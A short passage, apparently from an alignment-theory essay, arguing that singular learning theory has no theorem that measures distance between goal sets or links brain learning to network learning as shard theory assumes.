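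No existing theorem comes close to what Baker wants. Such a theorem would require a way to measure the distance between two sets of goals, which SLT does not have. Applying it would also require evidence that brains learn in a way the theorem covers, which would mean showing much the same similarity between brains and networks that shard theory assumes.
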